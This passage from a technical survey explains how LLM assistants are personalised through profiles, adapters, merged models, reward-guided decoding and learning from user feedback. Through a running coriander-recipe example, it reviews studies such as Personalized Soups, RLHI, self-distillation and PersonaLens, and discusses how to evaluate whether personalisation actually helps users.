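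Better representations could also include what people say about themselves. In a preliminary test on part of PRISM, the P-GenRM researchers gave o3 different kinds of information about each participant. Its accuracy was 62.4% with none, 63.3% with demographic details, 64.0% with a profile inferred from past choices, and 64.2% with the participant's own instructions for an ideal AI. Accuracy was 66.2% when the researchers combined the profile, the instructions and the participant's ratings of different qualities. The differences between the single sources are too small to rank them, but the combined result suggests that statements and choices contain partly different information.

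## Updating the model with personal signals

A profile or a personalised reward affects Mara's dinner only if it changes the replies she gets. A developer can train one shared policy that reads each user's profile, train separate weights for each user, merge several models that follow different preferences, or leave the weights unchanged and steer the model as it generates a reply. The choice determines what the provider stores for Mara, how much data she must contribute, and how easily she can withdraw a preference.

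### Text, weights or steering

With a shared policy, everything specific to Mara is in her profile. A profile of 300 tokens takes up about a kilobyte, so a million of them fit in roughly a gigabyte. The developer trains the policy once, on examples from many users, and Mara can change how it responds to her by editing a line of her profile.

Separate weights are usually an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the provider loads on top of the shared model. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA freezes $W$, trains two thin matrices $B$ (4,096 × 8) and $A$ (8 × 4,096), and uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. Together, $B$ and $A$ contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$.

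Even so, if each user's adapter takes 40 megabytes, a million users' adapters take 40 terabytes, and Mara has to supply enough examples to train hers. An adapter does make it easier for her to leave, because the provider can delete the file and everything training stored in it, whereas her influence on a shared model stays in the weights. But nobody can edit the file to remove only her preference about coriander.

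Reward-guided decoding uses a reward to choose among possible continuations while the model writes, without changing any weights. In the simplest version, the model writes several complete replies and Mara's personalised reward model picks the one with the highest score. A finer version adjusts the probability of every token $t$:

$$\pi_u(t) \propto \pi(t)\, e^{s_u(t)/\beta},$$

where $s_u(t)$ is the user's score for continuing with that token. Suppose the model is about to name a garnish, with probabilities of 60% for coriander, 30% for parsley and 10% for mint. If coriander scores −3 for Mara, the others score 0 and $\beta$ is 1, its probability falls to 7%, while parsley rises to 70% and mint to 23%.

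Adjusting tokens during generation requires a scorer that can judge an unfinished reply, but most reward models learn from finished ones. Choosing among finished replies works only if the model has written a suitable one. If 95% of its Thai curry recipes contain coriander, all four recipes in a set will contain it about 81% of the time, leaving Mara no alternative.

| Method | What the provider stores for Mara | Main cost | Data from Mara | Undoing a preference |
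|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared policy with a profile | A few lines of text | One training run for everybody, longer prompts | Enough for a profile | Edit the line |
| Separate weights | An adapter | One training run per user | Many examples | Delete the whole adapter or retrain it |
| Merged models | A few mixing weights | One training run per preference | Her choice of preferences | Change the mix |
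| Reward-guided decoding | A personalised reward | Extra computation for every reply | Enough to fit the reward | Change the reward or switch it off |

### Merging models: Personalized Soups

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to serve many combinations of preferences without training a model for each. They started from Tulu-7B, an early open model, and defined six preferences in three opposing pairs: elementary or expert, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. They used GPT-4 instead of human annotators to compare replies on one preference at a time, then trained a separate policy for each preference with reinforcement learning.

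A simulated user wants one option from each pair, and receives a weighted average of the three policies' parameters:

$$\theta = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + w_3\theta_3, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1.$$

If the policies share a starting point $\theta_0$ and training adds a change $\Delta_i$ to each, the average equals $\theta_0 + w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2 + w_3\Delta_3$. With equal weights, the user's model includes a third of each change. Averaging the parameters of several networks does not necessarily average their behaviour, but earlier experiments had shown that merged models often combine the abilities of the original models.

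This approach is attractive because it requires less training. Ten pairs of opposing preferences allow 1,024 combinations but need only 20 policies. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, they trained two more policies. Their main alternative was a single model trained with the preferences in its prompt, and they had to repeat its training on all 16 combinations.

GPT-4 and 24 crowd workers disagreed about which of the two was better. The averages in the table are win rates against five other methods.

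| Judge | Merged policies, average | Single prompted model, average | Merged policies against the single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.2% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| Crowd workers | 55.3% | 58.7% | 43.8% |

The crowd workers' judgements deserve more weight than GPT-4's, because GPT-4 had also supplied the training labels. The workers preferred the single model, a forerunner of today's shared policies that take a user's profile as input. Merging also makes sense only for preferences that many people share. A provider might train a policy for concise answers, but probably not one for avoiding coriander.

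### From a follow-up to a preference pair

Jin and colleagues trained a shared policy with Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), which turns WildChat conversations into preference pairs and attaches the user's profile to each pair. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B.

A language model makes the profile by reading a user's messages and listing up to five points about how that person likes the assistant to respond. In a sample of 5,000 users, it inferred that 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% beginner-level ones. Half seemed to want full answers and 36% concise ones, while 85% seemed to prefer a serious tone and 5% a casual one.

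One version of RLHI uses rewrites of the model's own replies. When Mara answers a recipe with "the same without coriander, please", the model uses her message to revise the recipe. The revision becomes the preferred reply to her original request, and the first recipe becomes the rejected one. The prompt for the revision includes instructions to keep the length similar, stay safe whatever the user suggests, and not mention the feedback.

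To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept only the users' messages and had Llama generate new replies from the surrounding conversation. The rejected replies are therefore not the ones users saw, and Mara's complaint could follow a recipe that contains no coriander. The revision would then have nothing to fix, though a filter might catch some of these cases.

The other version covers requests that users didn't follow up on. The model writes 64 replies to a request, and Athene-RM-8B, an existing reward model, uses the user's profile to score them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies form the pair. This yields far more training data than complaints do, but the reward model only estimates the preference. Mara never compared the 64 recipes, and the profile used to score them was also inferred from her messages.

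Both versions then train the policy with DPO. The loss keeps its usual form, except that the profile $p$ now appears next to the request $x$ when it measures how far training has raised a reply's log-probability:

$$m(y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x, p) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, p).$$

The paper's loss formula is missing its leading minus sign, so minimising it as printed would train the policy towards the rejected replies.

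For one of Mara's pairs, training might raise the log-probability of the curry without coriander by 2, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely, and lower the log-probability of the other curry by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is then $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$. Since $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, the loss is $-\ln 0.574 = 0.554$, down from 0.693 at the start of training.

If one of the five points in her profile mentions coriander, the policy can learn from this pair to connect that point with the winning recipe. If none does, the policy can learn only that a curry with coriander lost, and training may make it leave coriander out for everybody.

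### How much of the gain is personal?

Jin and colleagues tested the trained models on the last five conversations from each of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 inferred a profile from each user's earlier conversations, then judged on the user's behalf whether the trained model's reply or ChatGPT's original reply was better. The table shows how often o3 preferred the trained model's reply.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | No profile at use | Profile at use |
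|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the follow-up | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| Rewards that ignore the user | 47.9% | 48.4% |
| Rewards that depend on the profile | 51.3% | 52.5% |
| Rewrites guided by follow-ups | 52.0% | 54.9% |

Personal signals in training account for about 6.5 points of the 22.4-point improvement, from 32.5% to 54.9%. The other 15.9 points were achieved by a model that learned from rewards with no information about users and was given a user's profile only when in use. It reached 48.4%.

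Even the 6.5-point gap includes a difference in method, because the 54.9% comes from rewrites and the 48.4% from ranking many sampled replies. Within each method, the comparison is more direct. With ranking, making the reward depend on the profile raised the result from 48.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 4.1 points. With rewriting, letting the model see the follow-up first raised it from 47.3% to 54.9%, a gain of 7.6 points. Follow-ups also point out mistakes that would bother anyone, so the 7.6 points include some general improvement. The 4.1 points are therefore the better estimate of what knowing the user adds during training.

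The untrained model scored slightly worse when given a user's profile, while the model trained on guided rewrites gained 2.9 points. The model trained with profile-dependent rewards benefited only on opening requests, where its score rose from 50.3% to 54.7%. The profile made no difference on later turns, perhaps because the conversation had by then revealed what the user wanted. Both RLHI models followed instructions slightly less well when given a profile, with losses of one and two points.

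In a small human study, ten people compared replies in 50 turns each and preferred the two RLHI models to Llama without RLHI training 73% and 74% of the time. This confirms that training improved the replies, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because the Llama model had received no additional training, personalised or otherwise.

### What the filter removes

Guided rewrites improved the result by 23.4 points with a filter, but by only 2.5 points without it. Some of the unfiltered feedback was harmful or contradicted the user's own request, and some rewrites were worse than the originals.

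The filter drops a rewrite if Athene-RM-8B, given the profile, scores it below the original. It also drops pairs in which the rejected reply is short or scores very badly, or in which the two scores are more than one point apart. The reasoning is that short replies and large gaps tend to come from unclear requests. These rules improve the average pair, but they could remove Mara's. If someone asks brief questions and gets brief recipes, the replies will rarely meet the minimum length. If someone has an unusual taste, a rewrite that suits it is kept only if the reward model, given the profile, scores it at least as high as the original. Jin and colleagues didn't report whose feedback the filter removed, so its effect on minorities is unknown.

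They also tested whether it is better to learn from many users or from a few talkative ones. Training on 1,268 users, most of whom contributed only a few exchanges, beat training on the same amount of data from ten. One would expect this of a policy that has to learn to read any profile. The result doesn't show whether the ten users got a better assistant for themselves, which is the relevant question for training separate weights for each user.

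Adding personal signals did not harm the model's general ability. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of ordinary requests with no user information, the model trained with profile-dependent rewards scored 77.9%, compared with 77.0% for the model trained with rewards that ignored the user.

### Self-distillation: learning from hindsight

RLHI needs a second reply for each pair and a separate reward model for its filter or its rewards. Self-distillation from user interactions, a method from Kleine Buening and colleagues, needs neither. The model computes the probability of each token in its old reply twice, first after the request alone and then with the user's next message added to the prompt as a hint. Any token that becomes less likely with the hint was probably part of what was wrong with the reply.

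Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives token $i$ of the reply on the first reading, and $q_i$ the probability it gives the same token on the second, with the hint. The token's score, which they call its advantage, is

$$A_i = \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Suppose the model gave "coriander" a probability of 0.40 when it wrote Mara's recipe. With her message in the prompt, the probability at the same place is 0.10. The advantage is $\ln(0.10/0.40) = \ln 0.25 = -1.39$, so training makes the word less likely there. A token whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.30 has an advantage of $\ln 3 = +1.10$, so training makes it more likely. If the message barely changes a token's probability, the advantage is about zero.

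Scoring each token is more precise than using a preference pair, which rewards or penalises a whole reply. When a user asks for a more formal email, the method penalises words such as "Hey" and "Quick" in the earlier draft and leaves the rest mostly alone. When the next message is an unrelated arithmetic question, almost every token scores near zero. The method needs a model that can infer what the follow-up implies about the earlier reply, and weaker models showed smaller or more uneven gains.

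The paper also gives a theoretical argument that the method maximises the user's hidden reward. The argument assumes that the model treats the follow-up as a Bayesian would treat evidence about the reply, which is doubtful for complaints. "No coriander, please" is much more likely after a recipe with coriander, so a literal Bayesian would raise the probability of such a recipe. The method lowers it because the prompt tells the model to use the message as guidance. The experiments therefore support the method better than the derivation does.

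Unlike RLHI, the method stores what it learns entirely in the weights. If all users share those weights, opposite requests train them in opposite directions. Mara's message gives "coriander" a signal of −1.39, while a user who asks for extra might raise its probability from 0.40 to 0.80, which gives +0.69. The shared model learns from both, so it doesn't tailor the recipe to either user. Personalisation requires a separate copy or adapter for each user.

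### General gains from real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested for general improvement by training on about 50,000 exchanges from WildFeedback, a set of WildChat conversations selected for their feedback. They repeated the test with a random sample of WildChat. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* later reran the method on 15,000 exchanges from the data behind the WildReward models. The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B before and after training.

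| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval (explicit instructions) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildFeedback, original study | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Random WildChat, original study | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| WildReward data, later rerun | 44.5 → 41.8 | 82.6 → 79.8 | 62.3 → 60.5 |

The original gains for this model are modest but consistent. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval (37.9 to 46.1) but lost 1.2 points on difficult maths and coding requests. In the rerun, every score fell, and the same happened with a second model, Ministral 3 14B.

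The rerun shows that the method can damage a model under conditions fairly similar to those in which it helped. It doesn't refute the original result, because it used different conversations, trained an adapter and served as a baseline for a competing method. In all these experiments the logged replies came from OpenAI's older models, so each model was learning from reactions to replies it hadn't written. The method's basic form avoids this mismatch by learning from the model's own conversations.

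### Personal gains from simulated users

The personalisation experiments used the basic form with simulated users. In one, Qwen3-8B played a user who likes concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, and commented on each reply from Qwen3-4B, the model being trained. Qwen3-8B also acted as judge, and chose the trained model's replies over the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% of the time after 200. The trained model matched or beat the original model with the user's full profile in its prompt.

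When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 exchanges, the model reversed its behaviour quickly. In a longer test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user and introduced three compatible preferences, 500 exchanges apart. The model learned each new one without losing the earlier ones.

These results show that the update works when feedback is frequent and clear, which is rare in practice. The simulated user responded to every reply and had instructions to comment only on the preferences in its profile. If a real user corrects about one reply in six, close to one of the lower counts from WildChat, 50 corrections would take about 300 exchanges. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* analysed training logs and found that 97% of simulated feedback was relevant, specific and usable, compared with 50% of real feedback.

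The preferences were also unusually easy to learn because brevity and tone affect every reply, whereas Mara's dislike of coriander matters only when she asks about food. The judge was instructed to consider style and ignore factual accuracy, so a model could win 95% of the comparisons while making more mistakes.

### Which feedback should change the weights?

Self-distillation treats a message as a single signal, even if it contains several. Suppose Mara writes that the recipe leaves out how long to simmer the sauce, that she'd like it without coriander, and that she needs a wine to go with it. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* presents SLIFT, a system that splits such a message into parts and checks whether every good answer to the original request would have to satisfy each part.

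A curry recipe needs a cooking time, so the part of the message about cooking time is a "Fix" and changes the model's default behaviour. A good curry recipe may contain coriander, so leaving it out is a "Spec", which applies only under certain conditions. The question about wine is a new request, so it is "Null" and the model learns nothing from it. When Qwen3-8B sorted the parts of real users' messages, it labelled 19% as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. If those labels are roughly right, only about a fifth of what users write in response to a reply should change the model for everyone.

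SLIFT trains two adapters on the same frozen model. The first learns from the Fix parts by self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The second learns from the Spec parts. It takes the request and the first adapter's draft, and either approves the draft or specifies a change. It gets no information about who the user is, and the instructions for making its training examples forbid assuming a preference that the request doesn't reveal. It might learn to shorten an email to a busy manager, but the fact that Mara avoids coriander still has to come from her profile.

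On Qwen3-8B, SLIFT raised AlpacaEval from 44.5 to 47.7 and IFEval from 82.6 to 86.4, with almost no change in MMLU-Pro. Training the default behaviour on both Fix and Spec parts gave an AlpacaEval score of 44.6, close to the original 44.5, while training it on Fix parts alone gave 47.0. This supports keeping conditional preferences out of the defaults, but Ministral 3 14B doesn't show the same harm. It scored 64.6 with both kinds of feedback in the defaults and 64.3 with Fix parts alone.

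Teaching the second adapter when to leave a draft unchanged had a larger and more consistent effect. When it was trained only on examples that needed a change, IFEval scores fell by 14 points on Qwen3-8B and 12 on Ministral. The adapter had presumably learned to change drafts that already followed the instructions, much as a model trained only on examples where preferences are relevant learns to mention them everywhere.

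### When learning on the job decays

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated what happens when a model keeps learning from its users for months, which a single round of training can't show. It used very small models, Qwen3 at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day and, at night, trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. The study included 127 such runs, some a year long.

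Most of the runs were in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the score is out of 100. When the true outcome was used to judge attempts, the small model's score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week, and in a year-long run it stayed between 55 and 64. When the model judged its own attempts and could see the user's comments, its score reached 52 by about day 6, fell back to its starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. None of the four adapter designs, some of which aimed to protect earlier learning, prevented this decline.

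Kongsilp then used a separate model to judge each attempt from the user's reaction. One version of this judge counted politeness as approval. When a simulated shopper who got nothing thanked the assistant for trying and left, the judge gave the attempt full marks. In three of five runs, the assistant trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and its score collapsed to between 0 and 3 as it mostly stopped completing purchases.

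An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, then decided what it was. It misread give-ups and polite complaints as success 1.0% of the time, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs then stood at 53–60 after two weeks. But clear verdicts were rare, so these runs learned from only about two attempts a day. By day 60 they had fallen to 9–22, even though at least 90% of the attempts they learned from were successful. The cause is unknown, and Kongsilp suggests testing whether it is scarcity by giving the true-outcome judge equally few examples.

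Reading users' reactions carefully can't help when users don't know whether the assistant succeeded. In a customer-service simulation, customers often thanked the assistant sincerely even though it had used the wrong payment method or broken a rule. The judge read their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. When the true outcome replaced the judge's verdict, the rate still fell to 13%, perhaps because most of the successes came from airline tasks and the model got worse at other tasks.

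Across 97 two-week shopping runs, those that learned from a larger share of failures ended with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, as Kongsilp acknowledges, because a model that has already collapsed produces little except failures. The first night gives cleaner evidence, since all the models start at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that relied on users' reactions, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or below, compared with none of the other 13.

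The study may exaggerate the danger for a large commercial assistant. The models were tiny, the users were simulated, and the models in the shopping runs mostly learned to complete a purchase. The true-outcome runs also differed from the others because the model could not retry failed tasks and learn from the retries. The result does not transfer directly to self-distillation, which adjusts individual tokens instead of copying whole attempts. But praise can also produce strong token scores, so mistaken thanks might reinforce a failure there too. The longest personalisation test of self-distillation covered 1,500 exchanges, while a year of these runs involved almost 11,000 daily tasks, so its behaviour over that length of time is unknown.

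The results suggest a way to decide what belongs in a user's profile and what belongs in the model's weights. Mara's reaction to the curry is good evidence of her own tastes, but she may not be able to tell whether the recipe cooks the chicken for long enough. A developer can record her preference about coriander in her profile after a single clear message, and correct it later if it is wrong. Changing the cooking time would affect everyone's recipe, so it needs a check that doesn't depend on her reaction.

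## Testing whether personalisation helps the person

An assistant may be trained on a user's profile and a reward model fitted to their choices, and still not help them. An evaluation therefore needs to test separately whether the system predicts which replies the user would choose, whether its replies change to match those predictions, and whether the user is better off with the changed replies.

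A system can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Mara's reward model may rank a curry recipe without coriander above one with it, while the assistant still writes curry recipes that include coriander. Or the assistant may leave coriander out of every recipe but write such dull ones that she would rather use an ordinary recipe and pick out the leaves.

Few researchers ask whether personalisation benefits the user. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveys 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. All 31 report offline tests, without live users, and only two also report studies with real end users.

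### Predicting choices

On real choices from PRISM and Community Alignment, personal weights didn't reliably improve held-out accuracy. But those choices reflect both personal taste and general quality. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by using constructed replies. They took 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. For each question, the source dataset supplies a rubric, which is a short list of points that the user needed the answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer to cover those points and another to avoid them.

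Five annotators shared the work of scoring the answers from 1 to 5, and the model rewrote the ones they criticised. Answers intended to win averaged at least 4.8 for meeting the rubric, and those intended to lose averaged about 1.5.

Gemini-3-Flash, which had also written the answers, scored 75.94%, the highest accuracy of any reward model or LLM judge in any of the three domains. The models saw only the question and the two answers, so these scores don't measure how well a model learns about a user. If the answers differed only in whose taste they suited, a model with no information about the user should score about 50%.

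Ma and colleagues attribute the higher scores to overlap between personal rubrics and general good sense, but their own checks suggest other causes too. Annotators rated the losing answers lower for helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the winners), and simple classifiers based only on style picked the winner 61–65% of the time. With the correct rubric in its prompt, Gemini-3-Flash picked the winner 98–99% of the time. This shows that the labels follow the rubric, which is expected because the same model wrote the answers from it.

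Pasting a user's earlier questions into the prompt generally made the reward models less accurate. When a separate model first used those questions to guess the rubric, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and often did better than they had without any history. The difficult step therefore seems to be inferring what someone wants from their earlier questions. Even a perfect score would show only agreement with the rubric, because none of the 2,830 users chose between the answers.

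Ma and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They used each of six reward models to pick the best of 16 replies from a small model, and to train that model by reinforcement learning. An LLM judge scored the results against the rubrics. The rank correlation between these scores and benchmark accuracy was 0.26 for picking replies and 0.37 for training, higher than for an older benchmark. But a random ordering of six models would give correlations at least this high about a third of the time for picking replies and a quarter of the time for training. The reward model with the lowest accuracy came second in both tests.

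### From a good score to a good reply

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a provider can't afford to train a policy for each user and will use reward-guided decoding instead. This method adds a weighted personal reward to the base model's log-probability for each possible next token. Ordinary reward accuracy tests the reward alone, on finished replies. The paper proposes policy accuracy, which measures how often the combined score ranks the reply that the user preferred above another existing reply.

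The two measures can disagree. Suppose Mara's reward model correctly gives 1 to a curry recipe without coriander and 0 to the usual recipe with it. The base model assigns the usual recipe a higher average log-probability per token, −1.2 against −1.9 for the version without coriander. If the reward has a weight of 0.5, the combined scores are −1.2 with coriander and −1.4 without, so the decoder favours the wrong recipe.

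Rezk and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the measures. Tau is the share of pairs of methods that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.31 on Reddit TLDR, depending on the size of the base model, and from 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. A tau of 0.31 means the two measures agree roughly 65% of the time about which of two methods is better, and 0.08 means they agree roughly 54% of the time. These estimates are imprecise because the study compares only about eight methods. The table shows some of the results for Reddit TLDR.

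| Reward used for guidance | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy, largest base model |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate small network per user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Pooled | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| None | – | 64.6% |

All of these rewards except LoRe's made the base model worse at telling the preferred summary from the rejected one. LoRe's success may depend on the data, since the researchers describe the preferences in this version of Reddit TLDR as binary and stylistic. On PRISM, every personalised reward model had lower reward accuracy than the pooled one. The paper stresses that VPL still had higher policy accuracy than the pooled model, but this was true only with the two smaller base models. With the two larger ones, the pooled model was ahead by less than a point.

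Policy accuracy is measured on existing replies. To test what a system writes, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of researchers' papers. The system writes a title for each abstract, and the ROUGE-1 score measures how many words that title shares with the author's. The comparison method, in-context learning, puts a few retrieved examples of abstracts and titles in the prompt.

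| Size of base model (parameters) | No help | Best reward-guided method | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

Reward guidance worked better for the two smaller models, and retrieved examples worked better for the two larger ones. The paper's abstract gives the advantage of examples as 3–5 points for the largest model, but the difference between these scores is 2.9. At that size, titles produced with LoRe and with a pooled reward both scored 46.0, although the two methods' reward accuracies on Pref-LaMP were 66% and 85% respectively. Both title scores were close to the 45.5 that the model achieved without help.

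For a capable model, then, examples in the prompt are a sensible first choice. It is less clear how much of their benefit comes from personalisation, since they also show the model what academic titles look like. The preference pairs have a similar weakness, because the rejected title comes from another researcher's paper on a related subject, so a pooled reward model can often pick the right title by matching it to the abstract. People may also write differently from how they like to be answered; for example, Mara types in fragments but wants recipes in full sentences.

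Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, argue that models already produce well-matched replies and that the hard part is selecting them. As they generated more candidates, scores soon stopped improving when general reward models made the selection, but kept rising when they always chose the candidate closest to the user's own text. This rise is partly automatic, because the best of 100 candidates can't be worse than the best of the first ten. Better evidence for their view is that a small selector trained on similarity to users' own writing beat the general reward models on all nine datasets.

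### When a model marks its own work

Many studies rate replies with the reward model that shaped them, or with one of the same kind. Rezk and colleagues show that this can mislead. The reward model in GenARM, a reward-guided method, scored the guided titles above the unguided ones 99.8% of the time with the largest base model. Yet the guided titles were slightly less similar to the authors' real ones (45.2 against 45.5).

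The same circularity arises when a language model writes a user's profile, generates the reply and judges whether the reply matches the profile. Suppose a fifth of the entries in a profile are wrong, and the replies follow the entries 95% of the time. A judge that reads the profile will report 95% success, but the user gets what she wants only about 76% of the time. The judge can't detect the difference because it treats the wrong entries as correct.

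*PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) uses this design on a large scale. The benchmark takes the ages, countries and other demographic details of PRISM's 1,500 participants, but a language model invents their tastes in food, music and travel. One Claude model then plays the user and another judges the assistant. The procedure would not reveal whether the invented tastes matched the participants' real ones.

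Agreement between the judge and human annotators doesn't solve the problem if the annotators read the same profile. Li and colleagues, who trained models on profiles of Bluesky users, found that their judge agreed with the majority of their annotators 90% of the time. The annotators, nine computer science graduate students, chose the better reply for each profile they were shown. Their agreement supports the judge's reading of the profile, but only the person it describes could say whether the profile was accurate.

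Judges can also give high personalisation scores to responses that only sound familiar with the user. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a model to write as if it knew the user well, without giving it any user information. A judge with no user profile then scored the responses 8.89 out of 10 for personalisation, up from 1.90, although their overall quality score fell from 8.06 to 6.46. Giving the judge a user description reduced the effect but did not remove it.

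Their benchmark cancels this bias by assigning preferences at random. In one run, simulated users who write enthusiastically like persuasive replies, and in another they dislike them. The judge only rates how strongly a reply shows each quality, such as persuasiveness or elaborateness. If $p_{u,j}$ is user $u$'s preference for quality $j$ (positive for a liking, negative for a dislike) and $J_j(y)$ is the judge's rating, the reply's score is

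$$r(u,y) = \sum_j p_{u,j}\, J_j(y).$$

Suppose the judge is far too generous and rates a generic reply 8 for persuasiveness. The preference is +1 in half the runs and −1 in the other half, so the reply scores +8 and −8 equally often and averages zero. A system can therefore get a positive average only if it has learned something about the users.

The best method in the main comparison guesses each user's strongest preference from earlier messages and turns it into a style instruction. With Qwen-3.5-27B, its replies scored higher than generic ones for 64% of users, excluding ties. The figure was 74% when the researchers supplied the correct preference. This is good evidence that replies can move towards different users' preferences. It can't show that personalisation helps people, because the users and their arbitrary tastes are artificial.

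### What people thought of the replies

In the third stage of *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang and colleagues had five language models answer requests with and without facts from WildChat users' histories. They supplied only facts that annotators had already voted relevant. Three annotators then compared the two replies for 80 combinations of user and request. For each fact, they gave a score from 1 (strongly prefer the generic reply) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one).

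The annotators rated the personalised replies no better than the generic ones (3 or below) in 54.6% of cases, even though they saw the relevant fact beside each pair, which might have been expected to favour the reply that used it. The average rating was 3.18, so personalisation helped slightly overall.

| Rater | Average score | Correlation with the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | – |
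| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

All five LLM judges gave higher scores than the annotators did. Llama's scores were the highest, but they also correlated most strongly with the annotators'. Reward models trained on the human ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3.

Part of the inflation came from replies that explicitly mentioned facts about the user, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". Several judges scored these replies higher, while the annotators rated them about the same as other replies. Models that mentioned such facts more often in their own replies also rewarded them more as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred in the opposite direction, marking explicit mentions down by 0.39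 points. A developer who used one of these models to both write and judge replies would tend to get scores that favour the model's own habits.

The low correlations reflect the human ratings as much as the models. Any two annotators' scores correlated at only about 0.33. If a fourth annotator agreed with the others to the same extent, the fourth annotator's scores would correlate at roughly 0.44 with the average of the three, which isn't far above the best judges' correlations. So a model may have little more to learn from strangers' opinions about what suits somebody else. Zhang and colleagues say the person receiving the reply should ideally judge it.

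Balepur and colleagues interviewed 21 computer science researchers who used MyScholarQA, a tool that infers a profile from papers the user picks, proposes ways to tailor a report, and then writes it. The participants brought their own papers and questions, and were satisfied with 73% of what the tool produced. From their complaints about the rest, the team identified nine common faults that its offline tests had missed. For example, some profiles presented something from one paper as true of all the person's work, and some proposed changes would have narrowed the report too much.

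The researchers then asked four LLM judges to predict which outputs the participants had disliked. Since each disliked output came with two that the same person had liked, always answering "liked" would be right 67% of the time. No judge did significantly better than that. In the offline tests, judges had chosen personalised proposals over generic ones 91–95% of the time, but five people in a pilot study liked both kinds about equally often.

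All five of those people preferred the personalised reports to generic ones on their own questions. This is the study's most direct evidence of benefit, but the sample is small, and the participants could probably tell which reports were personalised because the personalised passages were highlighted.

### A test with the user as judge

In PRISM-X, returning participants chose between unlabelled replies to their own requests, which is fairly close to a sound test. A fuller test would give Mara three replies to the same request.

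| Reply | Information used | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | Mara's profile or fitted weights | – |
| Generic | None | Whether personalisation is worth having |
| Wrong user | A similar person's profile or weights | Whether the benefit depends on her own preferences |

The generic reply has to be a strong one, from the same base model with the same amount of ordinary preference training. Otherwise Mara may prefer the personalised reply because extra training made it better for everyone. That kind of general improvement accounted for most of the gain in win rates from RLHI.

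The wrong-user reply shows whether the system uses the profile, but the result depends on whose profile is substituted. In *PRIME* (2025), swapping in another person's history lowered every measure of performance, which the researchers took as evidence of real personalisation. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) argues that another person's history usually differs in subject as well as in preferences. If a profile full of car repairs replaces Mara's, the recipes may get worse because the system no longer has any information about food. The substitute profile should therefore come from someone who also asks about dinner.

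*Less Is Personal* (2026) matches records from other users on task, content, relevance and length. It also gives credit only if the true profile beats no personalisation. This is necessary because a wrong profile can do harm. If Mara picks her own version over the wrong-user version 70% of the time but over the generic version only 50% of the time, the system is using her profile without helping her.

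The user should write new requests herself, on subjects missing from the data used to build her profile, along with some where the profile ought to make no difference. The researcher shows her the replies in random order and asks which she would rather receive, allowing ties. The instructions used in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) are a good example to follow, because they focus on overall preference and don't imply that a more personalised answer is better. A reply that begins "Since you avoid coriander" reveals that it is personalised, so the researcher should also report the results without such replies.

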